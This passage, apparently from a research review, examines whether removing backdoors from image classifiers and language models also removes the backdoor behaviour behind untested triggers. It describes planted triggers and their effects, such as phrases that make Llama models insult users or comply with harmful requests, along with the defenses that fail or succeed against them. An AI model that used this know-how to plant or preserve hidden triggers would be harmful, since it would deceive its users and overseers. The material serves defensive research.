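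The number of examples also matters in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026), which compares two ways for a small network to fit the same data. The network can use a separate neuron for each example or a fixed set of neurons that the examples share. The paper proves that with enough examples, the shared solution has smaller weights. In experiments on modular addition, small transformers moved from memorizing to generalizing when training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. They kept memorizing when training only favored flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

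This suggests that a varied removal set favors the shared solution, but the model may reach that solution only very long after fitting its training data, so a short removal run might end while the exceptions are still in place. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their old values, so it would probably favor erasing a behavior over adding an inhibitor. Harwani didn't test this.

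Longer training doesn't always fix the problem. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) build a three-input network that relies on a shortcut when trained on all its data. Retraining from scratch without a small fraction ε of the data produces a network that relies on a different feature, which the full model never learned. Unlearning by training on random labels for the deleted examples never completes this switch, even with fine-tuning on the remaining data. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to the new feature's settles at (1 − ε)/(2ε), about 50 when ε is 1%, whereas retraining drives it to zero. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted examples, eventually completes the switch but can take nearly as long as retraining.

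The construction is artificial, and its target is a retrained model rather than the absence of a behavior. This matters most when a conditional behavior replaced something the model should have learned. If a model never learned to answer questions about the sea properly, weakening the conditional behavior won't teach it to.

### Variety matters more than volume

In the worked example, n is the number of different cues. Training on a thousand copies of one fishing question imposes the same requirement as training on a single copy, so the smallest change that meets it is also the same, and the extra copies do not help remove the behavior on held-out triggers.

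Near-copies fall in between. Suppose the cue-specific features of any two known triggers overlap by ρ, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. The formula still holds if one replaces n with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is one half, a thousand known triggers do less than two unrelated ones would, and with s = k = 1 the behavior on the rest of the region stays above 20%. Training takes advantage of whatever the known triggers have in common, and if they all begin "I'm planning a fishing trip", that phrase is cheaper to act on than the sea.

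Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a similar effect when they trained a Llama 2 model to forget facts about ten fictitious authors. The questions asking for the authors' full names all had the same form, and the training suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names themselves. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on name questions about other authors, it gave the forgotten names again.

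They repeated the unlearning after GPT-4o had reworded the questions into varied forms. The model forgot in fewer steps, and after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, relearning no longer brought the names back. The model also scored higher on the authors it was supposed to remember, averaging 0.31 compared with 0.16. This supports the idea that uniform examples lead training to act on an incidental feature they share. It's weaker evidence about diffuse triggers, because the rewording varied the form of the questions but not their subject, and the test measured resistance to relearning rather than behavior on held-out inputs. A direct test would hold the number of removal examples fixed and vary how many parts of the region they come from.

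### Retention data near the region

We can derive the factor k from the retention data. Suppose m retention prompts each have the shared feature and one feature of their own, both at size 1, and the model's output on these prompts must not change. If the shared weight falls by u, the weight on each prompt's own feature must rise by u to compensate, which adds mu² to the sum of squared weight changes. So k = 1 + m, and eight such prompts are enough to produce the k = 9 rows of the table.

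This overstates the danger in one respect, because a retention prompt with a good answer doesn't penalize making harmful advice even less likely. Such a prompt raises k only if the shared weight also contributes to good answers, such as those about tides, or if training penalizes any departure from the original model's outputs. If the link between the sea and the harmful advice is separate from everything else the model does with the sea, k stays close to 1.

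Qian and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a classifier of points on a plane. Group A, the points to forget first, lay in the middle, surrounded by group B. Forgetting A while retaining B lowered the classifier's weights in the center and raised them in the surrounding ring, which produced an inhibitor for A alone. They then unlearned both groups and retrained the classifier on B, and performance on A did not recover. When they instead assigned clusters of points to the groups at random, accuracy on A returned to 30%, compared with 93% when they had unlearned both groups together from the start. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the staged procedure gave clear protection with one unlearning method and weaker protection with another.

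Qian and colleagues wanted narrow inhibitors because these make relearning harder. Someone removing a diffuse trigger needs to avoid repeating the first stage of their procedure by accident. If R contains unrecognized triggers with answers that the suspect model wrote, training will suppress the behavior on S but train the model to keep it on nearby prompts.

Ordinary clean data can have a related effect when a model is learning a behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a teacher model instructed to answer in German produced number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences alone still answered in English. When the training data also included sequences that the same teacher had produced for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The clean examples may have ruled out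 changes that would affect every user, so the student tied the change to the name. Retention data might likewise rule out a general correction and leave only the known cues to distinguish S from R, although the experiment doesn't test removal.

Work on image classifiers gives some direct support. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) proposes a method that first forgets a class while protecting only unrelated ones. Also protecting closely related classes at that stage impaired the forgetting slightly, raising accuracy on the forgotten class to 7.13% on training images and 5.00% on test images. *Ascent Fails to Forget*, by Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), shows theoretically that when the data to forget and the data to keep are correlated, methods that use gradient ascent can end up further from the retrained model than the original model was.

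Leaving everything near the region out of R doesn't solve the problem either. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) emphasizes that retention data need to mark a clear boundary around the topic to forget, and reports that existing methods forget both too little and too much. R should include questions about the sea that never set off the behavior, with good answers, so that the model doesn't refuse or botch them, but with a diffuse trigger, nobody knows exactly which questions those are.

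### The case for easier transfer

There is a good argument that training on known triggers should generalize better when the trigger is diffuse. A model has to recognize unrelated strings separately because they share no wording or meaning, but it can't recognize a diffuse trigger that way. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers about the maritime industry, which the recipes never mentioned. The recipes and the maritime question must have shared some internal feature, and the weights acting on that feature must have extended the behavior to the new topic. A correction to those weights should spread in the same way, whereas exceptions would have to be learned one cue at a time.

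On this view, removal should spread more easily within a region of meaning than between unrelated strings, and it sometimes spreads even between those. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports that unlearning one random three-word trigger can disable others, apparently when the two removals shift the model's activations in similar ways. In image classifiers, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods damage performance on images similar to the forgotten ones, even where retraining would have preserved it. This spread is harmful when the similar images are worth keeping, but the same effect on held-out triggers would be useful.

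The argument is more convincing about how the behavior spreads than about how to remove it, because the easiest correction need not involve the feature that causes the problem. In the worked example, the behavior depends on the shared feature everywhere in the region, but one known cue with k = 9 leaves the held-out triggers at 96%.

Installation and removal also use different contrasting examples. When the fish recipes installed the behavior, the contrasting examples were recipes for other dishes, which presumably did little to keep any sea-related weights from changing. A careful removal set would include harmless questions about the sea, which might keep those weights fixed.

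The model may also use several features to represent what looks like one region. Fish recipes could activate one feature for fish, another for the sea and a third for travel or trade. Dubiński and colleagues found a lower rate of misaligned answers about a seafood dinner than about the maritime industry, which is compatible with this. If so, removal training on seafood questions could work for every other question about fish but barely affect the ones about shipping.

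## After a known trigger is neutralized, can other inputs still set off the behavior?

Most direct tests use image classifiers, where it is easy to check whether a picture gets the attacker's label. In these tests, other inputs usually still set off the behavior. It is harder to tell how much of this is left over from the backdoor, because a thorough search can also find inputs that fool a network that never had one.

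Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, planted backdoors in two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They added a trigger to 5% or 10% of the training images and relabeled them as class 0, which is airplanes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The four triggers were a white square in the corner, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern that a second network generated differently for each image.

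### A region behind the trigger

Such a network reduces an image to 512 numbers, its features, just before its last layer. The trigger moves images into a part of this feature space that Abad and colleagues call the backdoor region. (The trigger region T, by contrast, is a set of inputs.) Very different pixel patterns can produce similar features, so the researchers argue that many other patterns can also move images into the backdoor region. They call these patterns alternative triggers.

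To find which way the region lies, they computed an activation direction d, as in the first section, from the average features of the same images with and without the trigger. They then moved the features of 100 clean images along d without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target label was about 7% at the start, about 90% at 0.6 of the distance that the real trigger moves an image's features, and nearly 100% at the full distance.

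The test confirms that moving along d is enough to produce the behavior in the one network tested, but it doesn't show that d is specific to the backdoor. Only one linear layer comes after these features, so the class scores change at a constant rate along any straight line. A line from the average dog to the average genuine airplane would probably give a similar curve.

The search for alternative triggers adjusts an image's pixels, within a fixed limit, to make the target label more probable and to move the features along d. It produces each trigger for one image and one network. The search succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images before any defense, with a generous limit.

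### What the defenses left

Abad and colleagues tested two published defenses that don't require knowing the trigger. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, to weaken those that push images toward the target class. NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention maps of a clean network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the only combination they report for these defenses. Chance is about 10%.

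| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Generated pattern | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defenses, but none of these eight results is that high.

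The third defense is targeted unlearning in the sense used here, where a defender who has recovered the original trigger fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance, except for the generated patterns, and mostly preserved accuracy on clean images. But many alternative triggers found before the fine-tuning still worked afterward, and a new search on the repaired network also found effective triggers.

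They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that carried alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, those triggers still worked 96% to 99% of the time in six of the eight networks and 76% of the time in a seventh. The rate in the eighth was 18%, but this is little evidence of success, because a plain search with the same pixel limit had worked only 22% of the time on that kind of network before any unlearning.

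Abad and colleagues attribute the failure to the search covering a broad region, so that suppressing one alternative trigger leaves others available. That would explain why new triggers work, but not why the ones used in training still do. A more likely reason is that the triggers were made separately for each image and may have had little in common for the network to unlearn. Because the removal failed even on the known triggers, which is the weakest standard, we can't learn from it how far a successful removal would spread. The paper doesn't report whether the original white square still worked after this training, which would have been the more interesting measurement.

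### Would a clean network do the same?

These results would be strong evidence of a surviving backdoor if the same search failed on clean networks. But ordinary classifiers are well known to be vulnerable to small, optimized changes to their inputs. Abad and colleagues tested only the original triggers on their clean networks, where those triggers worked at about chance level, and they report no search for alternative triggers on a clean network in the main text or appendices.

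Their own figures are a reason to want that comparison. They also ran a plain search that aimed only for the target label and ignored d. With ResNet-18 and the same generous limit on pixel changes, it matched or slightly beat the guided search in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger. The guided search produces changes that line up better with d, but it is designed to reward that alignment. Because d itself raises the airplane score, a change that makes the network classify an image as an airplane for some other reason may also move the image along d.

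Their formal definition of the region doesn't distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one either. The region contains every set of features that the last layer labels as the target class, so it includes the features of a photograph of a real airplane, and a clean network has a region like that too. Their argument that alternative triggers are inevitable relies mainly on the network mapping many pixel patterns to similar features, which clean networks also do.

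The experiments show that small optimized changes can still push a repaired network to the attacker's label, but a clean network may have the same weakness.

Earlier work suggests that some weakness remains. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a small modification to the original trigger that would make it work again on defended networks, and ran the same search on clean networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the search succeeded 93.9% of the time on defended networks and 85.0% on clean ones, so most of the success on defended networks has nothing to do with the backdoor. The gap was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, at 71.0% against 39.8%. Over four combinations of network and dataset, the averages were 79.3% and 61.7%.

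Zhu and colleagues also identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and measured how similarly these neurons responded to triggered images before and after a defense. On their scale, a clean network scores 0 and the original backdoored network scores 1. Many defended networks scored high even though the original trigger had almost stopped working. A high score alone might mean only that the network still detects the trigger, like the language models whose output reported a trigger but did not show the triggered behavior. But in most cases the networks with higher scores were also easier to reactivate, which makes it more plausible that a link to the behavior survived.

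The clearest contrast with clean networks comes from unrepaired classifiers. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked people who had basic knowledge of machine learning, but didn't know the real triggers, to pick out suspicious patches of color in altered images. Their patches worked on 97% of inputs in poisoned classifiers and 6% in clean ones. Planting one trigger had therefore created others, which were visible patches that worked across many images. Only five people used this version of the method, and the study doesn't show whether their patches would have survived a defense.

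The three papers make it likely that a backdoor extends beyond its trained trigger and that common defenses leave part of it in place. How much they leave is uncertain. Measuring it would require running the same search with the same limit on clean, backdoored and repaired networks, and counting only the success above the rate on clean networks.

### From optimized pixels to green cars

Even a large excess over clean networks wouldn't tell us much about a diffuse trigger. An optimized change to an input is fitted to one network's weights and can exploit any weakness in them. People who ask about lighthouses don't tune their questions against the weights, and their questions share a subject, while the alternative triggers of Abad and colleagues may share only their effect.

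In the previous section's worked example, a search of this kind can strengthen the shared feature directly, as far as the pixel limit allows. If the behavior returns, and would not in a clean network, some link between the feature and the behavior has survived. But the feature's strength in natural inputs may no longer be enough to trigger the behavior. A repaired model could behave well on every ordinary question about the sea and still fail on an optimized input. That is a serious failure for someone worried about an attacker, but it isn't evidence that held-out questions about the sea still trigger the behavior.

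Semantic backdoors, such as the green cars from the first section, are a closer match. Sun and colleagues also proposed a method called SODA for removing them. Besides green cars, their triggers included plaid shirts, kangaroos on grass and left-turn signs against a dark background.

SODA needs no images that contain the trigger. It first raises the activation of each neuron in a late layer and records how the class scores change. If the neurons' pattern of influence on one class is abnormally different from the others, SODA treats that class as the suspected target. It then looks for the class the attacker took images from, such as cars, by checking which clean images give the target an unusually high score. It alters up to 100 clean images from that class until the network assigns them to the target. Finally, it fine-tunes the weights connected to the responsible neurons, using these altered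 images with their correct labels and a small set of clean images.

In 14 backdoored networks, the backdoor's success rate on natural trigger images fell from an average of 97.2% to zero, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The removal training used artificial inputs, but the behavior also disappeared on real green cars that weren't used in training. The inputs used for removal apparently don't have to look like the trigger region if they activate the same neurons.

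Some of those zeros rest on very few images. The CIFAR-10 success rates change in steps of about one seventh or one sixth, which suggests only six or seven test images per trigger. If the behavior still occurred 30% of the time, a test with seven images would miss it about 8% of the time. Rates on some of the other datasets suggest dozens of test images, so the overall result is more convincing than any one CIFAR-10 figure. The triggers are also fairly narrow. Green cars, for example, vary in shape and setting but share a color and an object type.

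Older defenses did worse on these triggers. NAD cut the success rate of all four artificial triggers to about chance in experiments by Abad and colleagues, but it left four of the 14 semantic backdoors working more than half the time.

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, used triggers that vary more. They trained networks to recognize celebrities but give the wrong identity when the face had a tattoo, a mask or sunglasses. The tattoo was always the same, but the masks came in several designs and the sunglasses were real ones in ordinary photographs. Two earlier defenses, I-BAU and FT-SAM, cut the tattoo's success rate to 24% and 9% respectively, but left the masks at 59% and 48% and the sunglasses at 83% and 26%. These results fit the idea that varied triggers are harder to remove, although the networks also differed in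 other ways.

Their own defense fine-tunes on clean faces and penalizes changes that would move a face's activations toward the average for the target identity. It has to know or infer the target identity but needs no example of the trigger. The attack's success rate fell to 5.0% for sunglasses, 2.4% for the tattoo and 3.3% for masks. In the sunglasses case, accuracy on clean faces also dropped from 93% to 72%.

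In another version, Amula and colleagues estimated the direction to penalize from a single reconstructed trigger. This worked on the tattoo and, with a further loss of accuracy, on the sunglasses, but attacks using masks still succeeded 56.7% of the time. One reconstructed pattern may not have represented all the masks well. The masks all shared the same target identity, so a defense based on the target could cover designs that nobody had reconstructed. This approach is harder to apply to a language model that gives bad advice about the sea, because the model has no single target label.

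### When the trigger moves to another class

A trigger can also keep its influence but produce a different wrong answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi examine this problem in text classifiers in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). They call it trigger shifting and credit Zhao and colleagues, who described it earlier in 2026. It can happen when a defender uses gradient ascent to make the attacker's label less probable on triggered inputs.

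The cause is visible in the gradient. Let p_k be the probability the classifier gives to class k, and let t be the attacker's target. If we treat the class scores as freely adjustable, a step of gradient ascent of size η changes them by

−η(1 − p_t) for the target and +ηp_k for every other class.

These expressions do not depend on the correct label. Suppose the classifier gives a triggered story about a foreign election a 90% probability for business, the attacker's target, 8% for sports, 1% for world news, the correct label, and 1% for technology. The step raises the score for sports eight times as much as the score for world news. After enough steps, the classifier may label the story sports, and the attack success rate, which counts only answers of "business", will be close to zero.

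Shifting can also happen with only two classes. In one experiment, Llama 2 classified film reviews as positive or negative, and an unusual sentence structure triggered it to answer "positive". The researchers compared their remedy with negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent.

| | Triggered negative reviews called positive | Accuracy on all triggered reviews |
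|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 6% | 67% |
| The proposed remedy | 20% | 79% |

The older method scores much better by the usual measure, but the two kinds of review are about equally common, so its figures imply that it called roughly 60% of triggered positive reviews negative. A model retrained without poisoned data was also about 79% accurate on these reviews, presumably because their odd sentence structure makes them harder to classify. The remedy therefore came close to normal behavior, although it left the attack success rate at 20%. The older method's accuracy varied widely over three runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

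The remedy pairs each clean input x with a triggered version x′ and trains the model to treat them alike. If p and q are its predicted probabilities for the two, h(x) and h(x′) its internal representations, and θ₀ the weights before the repair, it minimizes

classification loss on x + λ₁[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ₂[1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))] + λ₃‖θ − θ₀‖².

The KL terms measure how far apart the two predictions are, and the cosine term does the same for the representations. The last term penalizes large changes to the weights. Moving the trigger's effect to another class doesn't reduce this loss, because p and q would still differ.

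Chapagain and colleagues compared their method with the strongest alternative in each of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Their method did better in 30, judged mainly by how close accuracy on triggered inputs came to that of the retrained model. One of its worst results was for Mistral on news stories with the sentence-structure trigger. Its accuracy there was only 47%, and the alternative did no better, compared with 79% after retraining.

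*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent can remove backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, if the defender has real triggered examples. However, the method is unstable and often goes too far, damaging accuracy on clean inputs.

The paired method removes the influence only of triggers that the defender can insert. Chapagain and colleagues estimate these from suspected poisoned examples and offer no guarantee for any others. It is an open question whether removing the influence of these triggers also weakens others. The same question is open for language-model backdoors, where removing one trigger sometimes disables another. The method also requires that x and x′ should have the same answer. That is reasonable for a film review with an added phrase or a rearranged sentence, but not for the maritime question, which has no untriggered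 counterpart with the same answer.

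## Does removing one trigger also remove others?

Training a language model to ignore one trigger can disable other triggers that the training data never contained. This doesn't always happen, and the cases where other triggers still work help predict what to expect when a trigger covers a broad region of meaning.

### Overwriting a known phrase

A backdoor is easy to remove if its trigger is a fixed phrase that the defender knows. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, trained Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models to begin their responses with "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". They then added the phrase to ordinary prompts and fine-tuned the models to give the ordinary responses, a method they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to at most 0.02%. Fine-tuning on clean data without the phrase left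 the rate at about 95% or higher.

They chose overwriting over gradient ascent because a triggered response could contain the insult followed by a good answer, and gradient ascent would make both less probable. Overwriting also specifies what the model should do instead, which makes the trigger shifting that *Don't Shift the Trigger* found with gradient ascent less likely.

Li and colleagues then assumed that the defender knew the insult but not the phrase. They froze the model and searched for a "parrot prompt", a short series of artificial token vectors that makes the model produce the insult when placed before any prompt. Next they froze the parrot prompt and trained the model to respond normally despite it. This training never used the real phrase, but the phrase's success rate still fell to between 0% and 0.34%. The success rate fell just as far when they built the parrot prompt from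 only the first token of the insult, although this version lowered scores on a general knowledge test by two to four and a half points.

This worked much better than the similar attempt with alternative triggers in image classifiers, probably because Li and colleagues optimized one parrot prompt for all inputs, which gave the model a single thing to unlearn. But the parrot prompt and the real phrase both set off the same backdoor, so we can't tell from this result whether removing one backdoor can also remove others that an attacker planted separately.

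### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this with eight backdoors in each of six models. Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", inserted after the first 25 to 50 words of a web text. Two of the backdoors make the model continue the text in French or German, two make the continuation positive or negative in tone, and two make it uppercase or lowercase. The last two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

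The researchers planted all eight backdoors in two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models by training them for 50 steps on web text, with 1% of the samples devoted to each backdoor. The other two models are from the Gaperon family, whose developers had already planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for another 20 steps on fresh web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the text after it unchanged. At 1,024 samples per step, about 200 of the roughly 20,000 samples contained the trigger. A control run used text without any triggers. They then tested every trigger on 1,000 unseen texts.

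The control run left the backdoors about as strong as before, so any effect of the other runs came from the triggered samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also disabled the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. Removing the French or German backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

Removing other kinds of backdoor had much less effect on the two fixed sentences, "Bob" and "Alice", which still worked nearly every time. Removing "Bob" or "Alice" did affect some of the other backdoors, though removing "Bob" left the French one almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behavior does. Removing the sentence would then disturb components that other backdoors also use, but removing the other backdoors wouldn't disturb enough of what the sentence depends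 on. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor weakened the French and German ones, and removing either language backdoor weakened the lowercase one, even though they came from different stages of training. These results count against the explanation that removal spread only because the researchers had planted all the backdoors together in one short run.

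How far removal spreads also depends on the strength of the training. The researchers varied the share of triggered samples while removing the French and positive-tone backdoors from Llama 3.1 8B. As the share rose, the effect on the other seven backdoors grew quickly and then leveled off. A higher learning rate also increased the effect. At the standard settings, this spread did little harm to the model's general performance, as its scores on three general tests stayed within 1.2 points of the control's.

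### Comparing what two removals change

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* proposes that removing one backdoor disables another when both removals would change the model in similar ways. To test this, the paper introduces a measure called Cross Activation Shift Distance. Comparing the removal of the German backdoor with the removal of the French one, for example, takes four steps.

1. Run English texts that end in the French trigger through the original backdoored model and through the model from which the French backdoor has been fully removed.
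2. For each attention head and each MLP block (the components that make up a layer), measure how far the activation at the last token differs between the two models, and average this over the texts. The result is a list with one number per component, the reference shift.
3. Run the same texts through a model that is k steps into the removal of the German backdoor, and make a second list in the same way, again by comparison with the original model.
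4. Subtract one list from the other, component by component, and add up the absolute differences.

In symbols, if d_k(ℓ) is the average shift of component ℓ after k steps of the German removal and d_ref(ℓ) is its reference shift,

CASD_k = Σ_ℓ |d_k(ℓ) − d_ref(ℓ)|.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing the German one shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. At the start of the German removal nothing has shifted, so the distance is the sum of the French shifts, 1.0. It falls as the German removal shifts the same components by similar amounts.

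If the explanation is right, a smaller distance should go with a lower remaining success rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that disabled the French backdoor were the ones whose distance ended below 300. The researchers measured this relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together. It was 0.875 to 0.945 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.721 for the larger Gaperon model.

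The Llama and Qwen figures are reported as means, but three of the four match correlations that the appendix computes over all backdoors pooled. Averaging the separate correlations for each backdoor still gives about 0.9 for the two 8-billion-parameter models, but only 0.66 for the smallest Llama and 0.73 for the smallest Qwen. Both values are lower partly because these two small models had learned the letter-case backdoors poorly. Measuring shifts by straight-line distance instead of cosine distance also lowered the pooled correlation for the larger Qwen model, from 0.904 to 0.725.

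#### A sudden drop

The success rate stays high as the distance shrinks, then drops sharply at a critical distance. The removals that left "Bob" working never came close enough to its reference shift.

A gradual change inside the model can produce a sudden drop like this. In the worked example two sections ago, the behavior started with a logit of +4. Lowering the logit to +1 leaves the behavior with a probability of 73%, and lowering it to −1 leaves 27%. The tests in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* always took the model's most probable next token, which makes the drop sharper. If the only alternatives are the behavior and a normal response, the model produces the behavior every time at +1 and never at −1.

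So a backdoor that still works 100% of the time may already be much weaker, and one that has stopped working may be only just below the threshold. Anyone measuring whether removal transfers to other triggers should therefore record the probability of the unwanted response as well as whether it appears.

#### Cause or consequence?

I̶t̶ is less clear that similar shifts explain why removal spreads.

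If a model stops writing French after the French trigger, its activations on that trigger must have changed, probably in much the same components as when training removes the French backdoor directly. So a small distance could be a result of disabling the backdoor rather than the reason the removal spread. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals could push the same component in opposite directions and still look identical. A better test of the explanation would measure how similar two backdoors are before removing either.

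### Did the models just learn to ignore strange words?

All eight triggers have the same form, which *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* names as a limitation. Removing one trigger may have taught the models a weak tendency to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text, enough to disable the fragile backdoors but not the robust ones. The models can't have learned to ignore all such words, because "Bob" and "Alice" still worked.

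To test triggers of different forms, the researchers replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor. They attribute the limited spread to their choice of pair, and expect that French and letter-case backdoors would have affected each other more. This is modest evidence, from one pair in one model, that removing a trigger can weaken another of a different form.

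Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They began with models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular question structure. Acting as a defender who didn't know the trigger, they planted a second backdoor that had the same effect but was triggered by the word "BadMagic". They then removed this dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the models to refuse 200 harmful requests that contained "BadMagic".

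The table gives the success rates of the original triggers in Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, it includes ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, without a trigger.

| Original trigger | No defense | Refusal training without a trigger | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Question structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

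In Qwen and Mistral models, all three triggers still worked on 3% of requests or fewer after the same procedure. Each test used 99 requests, so 7% means the trigger worked on seven of them. The defender almost completely removed two diffuse triggers, Shakespearean style and question structure, without training on examples of either.

Similarity in form between the triggers explains little of this. Before the researchers planted the dummy backdoor, the word "BadMagic" already set off the random-string backdoor in Llama 33% of the time, compared with 5% for requests without any trigger. That backdoor evidently responded to strange words in general, so removing the "BadMagic" backdoor partly meant training on a word that already triggered the random-string one. But "BadMagic" set off the Shakespearean backdoor only 9% of the time and the question-structure backdoor only 5%, close to the rates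 without a trigger.

The backdoors do have similar effects. Iwahana and colleagues computed an activation direction for each trigger in models that still had both backdoors. In the middle and later layers, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, where 1 means they point the same way. The researchers measured this before removal, which avoids the problem of cause and consequence described above. They caution that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity.

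The models may have lost the link between the trigger and the behavior, or they may just have become better at refusing. The right response to every test request was a refusal, so a model could do well by refusing harmful requests in any wording. Iwahana and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoided this problem, in which the triggers made a Mistral model begin its answers to harmless questions with "You are stupid". After they planted and removed a dummy backdoor with the same insult, all three original triggers worked 3% of the time or less. The model's helpfulness score also dropped, from about 4.6 to about 4.0 out of 10.

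Removal became unreliable when the two backdoors had different effects. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor that produced the insult didn't consistently remove one that produced harmful compliance. A defender therefore needs to know the unwanted behavior, even if they don't know what triggers it.

#### Features that different backdoors share

Backdoors with different effects may share some internal mechanisms, which would help explain why removing a letter-case backdoor can disable a French one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such mechanisms with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Qwen3 8B, they found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then tested these features on other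 backdoors.

Suppressing one of the five features while the model ran cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabeled the sentiment of reviews and by 79% for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. The reduction was smaller for a backdoor that refused harmless requests (44%) and for a second sentiment backdoor, which the researchers had planted by editing the weights directly (42%). Suppressing a different feature eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the first sentiment backdoor.

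The overlap is therefore partial, and no single feature controls every backdoor. These experiments suppressed features without training the model, so they support a possible explanation for why removing one trigger might remove others, but they don't show that fine-tuning acts on the same features.

### Gathering unknown triggers before removal

A defender can try to make backdoors more alike instead of relying on what they already have in common. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Backdoor Collapse* with a method called Locphylax. The defender plants two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both make the model answer "What can I say". An extra loss term pulls the two groups of triggered prompts together by penalizing the squared distance between each prompt's final-layer activations and the average activations for both triggers.

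After a defender plants new triggers, the model tends to group prompts containing the attacker's trigger with prompts containing the planted ones, even though the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger. In one example, a Llama 3 model had learned to put "Aha" before its verdict on a film review when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". After the defender planted the new triggers, the same prompt produced "What can I say", the response tied to those triggers. The defender then fine-tuned the model to respond normally to the planted triggers, and the model went back to giving the plain verdict on this prompt too.

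Locphylax reduced the average success rate to 4.4% across three models and three trigger lengths. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 41% to 90%, depending on the model.

A model that is about to give the same answer to all of the prompts should have similar activations for them in the final layer, so it isn't surprising that they gather there. A test on attention heads is more informative. Lin and colleagues replaced the learned attention pattern of individual heads in the most important layers with a uniform one. This cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger by an average of 40% before they planted the new triggers, and by 94% afterward. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the model handled the new triggers. Planting the new triggers seems to have made the model process the old one through the same mechanism, which the defender could then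 remove.

None of the attacks in these experiments uses a topic or situation as its trigger. The triggers include "cf", "CalatheaOrnata" and "Current year 2024". The longest is always the same passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, so it is a fixed string, unlike the Shakespearean style that Iwahana and colleagues used.

The only trigger without a fixed string is a sentence structure that opens with an adverb, as in "Maliciously, write a script". It still worked 23% of the time after the defense, compared with 0% to 7.5% for the fixed strings in the same model. This could mean Locphylax is weaker against diffuse triggers, but the planted behavior and the dataset also differed, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often this trigger worked before the defense.

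### Predictions for a diffuse trigger

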